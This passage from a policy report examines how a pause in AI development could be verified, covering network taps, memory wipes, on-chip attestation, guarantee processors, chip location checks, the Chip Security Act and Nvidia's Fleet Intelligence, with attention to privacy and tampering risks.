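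The owner's archive would also tempt attackers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would need at most 1,260 petabytes of storage, or about 45,000 large hard drives, to keep a year of answers. They put the cost at roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and expect that more efficient storage could greatly reduce it. The harm to customers' privacy could be more serious than the expense. A company that now deletes conversations after a month would have to keep them for as long as the agreement required. If a patient asked it to delete a conversation about her illness, the company might have to refuse, because the verifier could later pick that conversation's fingerprint to check.

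The random checks themselves would expose very few conversations. With 3,000 checks a day among 17 billion requests, someone who sent fifty requests every day would have about a one in 300 chance of having any of them opened in a year. The computers would examine an opened request inside the sealed facility, and no human would need to read it.

This protection disappears if the verifier can choose which records to open. If she knows that a foreign minister uses the chatbot every morning at eight, she could ask for records from that time every day and hope to learn something from them. The owner could prevent this by insisting that both sides choose the records together, as they choose the gateway's random numbers. Cankaya would also let the owner label fingerprints by type, such as "answer to a prompt" or "file download". These labels would help the verifier make useful checks, but they shouldn't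 identify the customer.

A company has good reason to fear that the monitoring equipment could be used for spying, as the UN's camera system in Iraq reportedly was. Splitters and cross-checks are a much better defence than the UN had, at least against a device that sends secrets out through the monitored cable. They don't stop a device with a hidden radio transmitter, so the plan needs many guards and sensors.

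A government that pauses its own companies could use a simpler version, since it wouldn't need chips that satisfy a foreign state. But many customers would worry more about their own government reading their prompts than about a foreign one doing so. A journalist or an opposition politician, for example, would have good reason to want the same sealed facility and narrow answers.

### The first pilots

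Two groups have started testing parts of such a system on real machines, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is putting network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s and re-running some of the work. Its pilot uses DiFR, a method that allows for small numerical differences between runs. The start-up Lucid Computing has a testbed of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring.

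Lucid's arrangement is especially useful because the attacking team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. A company testing its own product might choose easier attacks.

The article gives no performance figures for either project, but Amodo's hardware has produced some measurements. Amodo hosted the H200 used in both power experiments. It has also tested memory wipes, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data to leave no room for a hidden model, then checks that the data is still there. Based on first tests with H200s, Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow. Skipping the disks would cut the time to about 43 minutes, but the owner could then hide a copy of the model on them.

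This is much too slow for one of the stricter proposals. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, inference checks would substantially slow secret training only if the verifier wiped memory every few minutes, accounted for more than 95% of the chips' computation, or reduced the capacity for smuggling data out in answers to below 0.01%. The author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of these. The estimate behind the three-day smuggling example corresponds to about 0.5% of what the answers could carry. If both figures measure the same thing, re-execution would have to become about fifty times stricter to get below 0.01%.

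Researchers have disagreed about how close this technology is to being usable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a "digital perimeter" that fingerprints a cluster's traffic. The Oxford group is fairly optimistic. It thinks some chips can already support limited checks on less sensitive work, although the most sensitive work would require serious investment in security. Baker and colleagues think either network taps or power sensors could eventually verify compliance on their own if fully developed, but they warn that without much more research, a party determined to cheat could get around them.

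The 2026 experiments support parts of both views. They make it much more plausible that a meter could recognise training on a single chip, but they don't show that thousands of meters and taps would still work if a state tried to defeat them. A verifier who installed this equipment now should probably keep inspectors on site as well, and the owner would then have to protect secrets from both the equipment and the inspectors.

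## Monitoring built into AI chips

With taps and meters, the verifier doesn't have to trust the chips, but somebody has to install, guard and inspect the equipment. If the chips could produce reliable evidence about their own work, fewer outsiders would have to enter the data centre. Some chips can already do a little of this, because companies that rent computers want to know that nobody has tampered with the machines.

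### How a chip reports on itself

A chip with secure boot checks at startup that its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) carries the maker's digital signature. It won't run firmware without a valid signature, so the owner can't simply install a version that gives false readings.

Attestation gives outsiders evidence of what software and settings a chip is using. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip a secret key and a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Later, the chip calculates fingerprints of its software and settings and signs them with the key. A verifier in another country can check the signature without touching the chip.

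Confidential computing protects data while a chip is using it. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent, but a computer has to decrypt the file to work on it, and the machine's operator could normally read it then. Confidential computing decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the operator's software can't read. A hospital could use this to analyse patients' records on rented machines.

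Nvidia offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring its data-centre chips. According to Nvidia, a small program on the server collects the chip's signed measurements and sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that its firmware is up to date and unaltered. It doesn't show which model the chip is running, so enforcing a pause would require more than this check.

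### One claim, from measurement to signature

Suppose a pause lets an operator keep serving model X, and the operator claims that a certain chip ran only X last week. Here is a simplified account of how the chip could support that claim.

When the pause begins, the verifier receives a fingerprint of X's weights. The two sides also agree on a loading program, which is the only software that can put a model on the chip. When the chip starts on Monday, secure boot checks the firmware, and the firmware takes a fingerprint of the loading program. The loading program takes a fingerprint of the weights and stops if that fingerprint doesn't match X's. It must also block later changes to the weights, or the operator could load X and then train it further.

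Each start and each load adds a numbered entry to a log, so deleting an entry would leave a gap. At the end of the week, the verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the log and the software fingerprints, and returns the result. Because the number is new, the operator can't reuse an old report.

The verifier learns which chip sent the report, what software it was using (including the firmware version), when it restarted, and that its weights matched those of a particular model, but doesn't see the weights themselves or customers' prompts. Reports from twenty thousand chips would still show how many were running each of a company's models, which would give a competitor a good idea of what was selling. The chips could avoid this by confirming only that they had run some approved model. The firmware version is also sensitive, because it could tell an attacker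 which known weaknesses the owner hadn't fixed.

The "only" in the claim is the hardest part to prove, because the log has to cover the whole week and the chip must be unable to start in any other way. Undeclared chips send no reports.

Confidential computing can also make a pause harder to enforce. A customer could rent chips and train a forbidden model without the data centre's owner being able to see it. The owner could then vouch for how the chips were used only if the protected software also enforced the pause.

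### A secure processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a more ambitious proposal. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple describe a "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip and can check or block data going in and out. Both are inside an enclosure that wipes any secrets and disables the chip if it detects tampering. The guarantee processor checks compliance with rules locally, so it can release a signed answer without releasing the figures behind it.

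A guarantee processor could privately calculate exactly how many operations a run used. If the run took 6 × 10^23 operations and the limit was 10^24, the verifier would learn only that the run was under the limit. This would avoid the choice in reporting laws between an exact figure, which helps rivals, and a wide range, which is less useful to the verifier.

The guarantee processors would have to pass each model's running total from chip to chip along with the data, because counting each chip's work separately would miss a large run spread across many chips. In a run of 10^24 operations on twenty thousand chips, each chip does only 5 × 10^19, far below the limit.

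Ansari compares this design with two others for counting operations on the chip.

| Design | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Monitors everything going into and out of the chip | One enclosure to protect | A single point of failure; unknown effect on speed |
| Thousands of small blocks across the chip | Each uses up a licensed allowance of work | A cheat has to defeat many blocks | The blocks have no shared enclosure |
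| Existing performance counters | Adapts counters already in Nvidia's H100 | Cheapest and quickest | Designed for finding faults, so easier to tamper with |

Ten thousand of the small blocks would need less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules when data-centre companies cooperate, and using guarantee processors when the verifier needs stronger evidence. A government pausing its own companies could therefore start with much simpler technology than two rival states would need.

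### China's questions about the H20

All these designs depend on trusting the chip's maker. A maker that kept copies of the chips' secret keys could sign false reports about what the chips were doing. It could also build in a hidden way to read protected data or switch the chips off. A Chinese inspector would have to accept an American company's word about American data centres. Chinese owners of American chips would also worry that the monitoring did more than its maker admitted.

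Nvidia has already faced such suspicions over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. On 31 July, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. It also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

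Representative Bill Foster made one of those calls before he introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. He told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, and that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips. His comments gave China good reason to ask questions, but they aren't evidence that the H20 had a hidden off-switch.

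In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and argued that backdoors would help hackers. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that would have let the government obtain the keys to people's messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the possibility of government access made people distrust it.

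The comparison is a good argument against secret access and control by one government. It is weaker against guarantee processors, because Ammann and Dalrymple want independent experts to be able to examine the design, whereas Clipper's encryption method was classified. But someone who controlled the processor's updates could still misuse it.

Nvidia would find it very hard to prove its denial, because engineers can test for a known backdoor but can't easily rule out every hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Both sides also had other motives. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. The Chinese government has since been slow to let companies buy the more powerful H200, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). The government may be worried about security or may want companies to buy Chinese chips.

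### The Chip Security Act

The American chip industry also resisted tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

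The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version didn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown to their chips. The Commerce Department could instead accept periodic visits to the buyer's site. The department would have a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knew when a visit was coming could move the evidence first, and wants visits to be random or at very short notice.

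A bill in Congress would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress still had to pass the package for the bill to become law.

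A few days earlier, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their chips are, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The service already monitored more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia had previously described it as optional, but it no longer is for those companies. Nvidia had also said that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology, which the new requirement doesn't contradict because Fleet Intelligence is software that customers install on their servers.

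### What a location check gives away

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location using "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 km through an optical fibre. If a chip in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within three milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. Radio signals are faster, so a cautious verifier would allow 450 km. Either way, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 km away.

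The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but he can't make the signal travel faster than light. He could cheat by copying the chip's secret key to a computer near the server, so this method also depends on the key staying in the chip.

A chip's reply to one server shows only that the chip is somewhere within a large circle, and replies to more servers narrow the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The two sides could limit what the check reveals by using fewer servers, or by having a third party keep the timings and report only whether the chip is in the permitted region.

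This works well for catching smugglers, because the verifier only needs to know that a chip hasn't gone somewhere forbidden. A pause is harder to verify. If China declared a data centre outside Shanghai, a regional check couldn't tell whether a thousand of its chips had moved to an undeclared warehouse nearby, so someone would still have to count them. But if all the chips identified themselves, even regional locations would show the United States roughly how China's computing power was distributed, and exact locations would also give it a list of targets.

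Location software can also collect other data. Fleet Intelligence records power use, temperature, network connections and how busy the chips are. Nvidia describes the program on the server as read-only and publishes its code, so customers can check what it sends. Still, if the required version sends all this data, an American company will learn how much work its foreign customers' chips are doing. If the power readings are detailed enough, they might also help the company distinguish training models from running them for users.

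The Chip Security Act covers chips that leave the United States. It would help the American government find other countries' chips but wouldn't give China any evidence about American data centres. For a pause, both countries would need to monitor their own chips too, including Chinese-made ones.

### A design that rivals could share

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival states could come to trust the same monitoring hardware. The states could review an existing design, but a reviewer might miss a deliberate weakness. People have long suspected that America's National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two encryption standards. The states could instead design the hardware together and make each side justify every choice, so that a strange choice would attract attention.

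If the two sides couldn't work together that closely, they could fit each device with two guarantee processors, one made by each side. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They could also put one side's enclosure inside the other's. If one set of security parts added 5% to the price of a chip, two sets might add 10%.

The states would also have to watch the factories, since a sound design is no help if somebody alters it during production. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident staff from each bloc and random testing. Suppose inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat has altered a thousand devices, the chance of finding at least one is

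1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If someone has altered only one chip, random testing has a 0.1% chance of detecting it. Random testing is therefore reasonably good at catching someone who wants to train a large model on thousands of altered chips. It is much less effective against a thief, who may need only one altered chip to steal the weights.

Monitoring the factories would also expose the chip-maker's secrets. Inspectors could concentrate on the production line for guarantee processors, which might not need the most advanced manufacturing methods. But they would also have to check the factories that make AI chips, because otherwise a manufacturer could secretly produce chips without guarantee processors.

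### When the chip's owner is the suspect

In 2025, researchers with physical access to commercial confidential-computing hardware defeated its protections. Intel and AMD, whose processors were among those affected, replied that they hadn't designed these protections to withstand physical attacks, and neither promised a general fix for existing machines.

That answer is fairly reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, where the main dangers are hackers and other customers, and the company that owns the machines has guards and wants to protect its reputation. In a pause, however, the owner might cheat. The owner can keep a chip in their own laboratory for months and use whatever equipment their government can provide. If they extract the secret key, they can sign a report that the chip is serving model X while it trains something else. Shavit's plan to have chips save fingerprints of their weights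 has the same weakness.

A strong enclosure would make this harder, but Ansari doubts that one can be completely tamper-proof. He argues for making tampering evident instead, as nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors could visit occasionally and check the enclosures of randomly chosen chips for damage. They would learn where the chips were and how the building was laid out, but they wouldn't have to read code or question engineers about their methods.

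### Is it worth building?

Hardware monitoring could expose much less than human inspection. A resident inspector may remember a training method, whereas a well-designed guarantee processor would release only the answer to an agreed question. The hardware could also protect developers from theft. If the model weights were encrypted and only approved chips had the keys, a thief who copied the file couldn't use it.

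The disadvantage is that one design mistake could affect millions of chips. Someone who found it could attack every site that used those chips, whereas a dishonest inspector can betray only the sites she visits. Updates could repair some flaws, but an attacker who gained control of the updates could add new ones.

Some of the designs can also disable the chip. A chip with a licensed allowance stops when the allowance runs out, so whoever issues the licences could shut it down by refusing to renew them. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in such a system to restrict the other's chips. An enclosure that disables the chip after tampering could do so by mistake, or an attacker might trigger it. Patients could be harmed if a hospital's systems ran on those chips.

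Lawmakers have recognised some of this danger. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an early draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. A similar rule would make sense for a pause. Chips that only report are much easier to justify than chips that can stop work, because a false alarm would lead to an inspection instead of a shutdown. But a government determined to cheat could ignore the alarm and keep training until the inspector arrived.

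Hardware monitoring would also take years to deploy. Ansari found no working prototypes of on-chip counting designed for this purpose. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop it, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. If they started in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. Ammann and Dalrymple think a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop their design far enough to hand over to industry, but companies would still have to manufacture it and replace their existing chips.

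Simpler checks could start much sooner. Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips already support attestation through Fleet Intelligence, but its older Hopper chips, including the H100, don't. A government that imposed a pause in the next few years would therefore have to switch off many older chips, or monitor them with inspectors, network taps and power meters.
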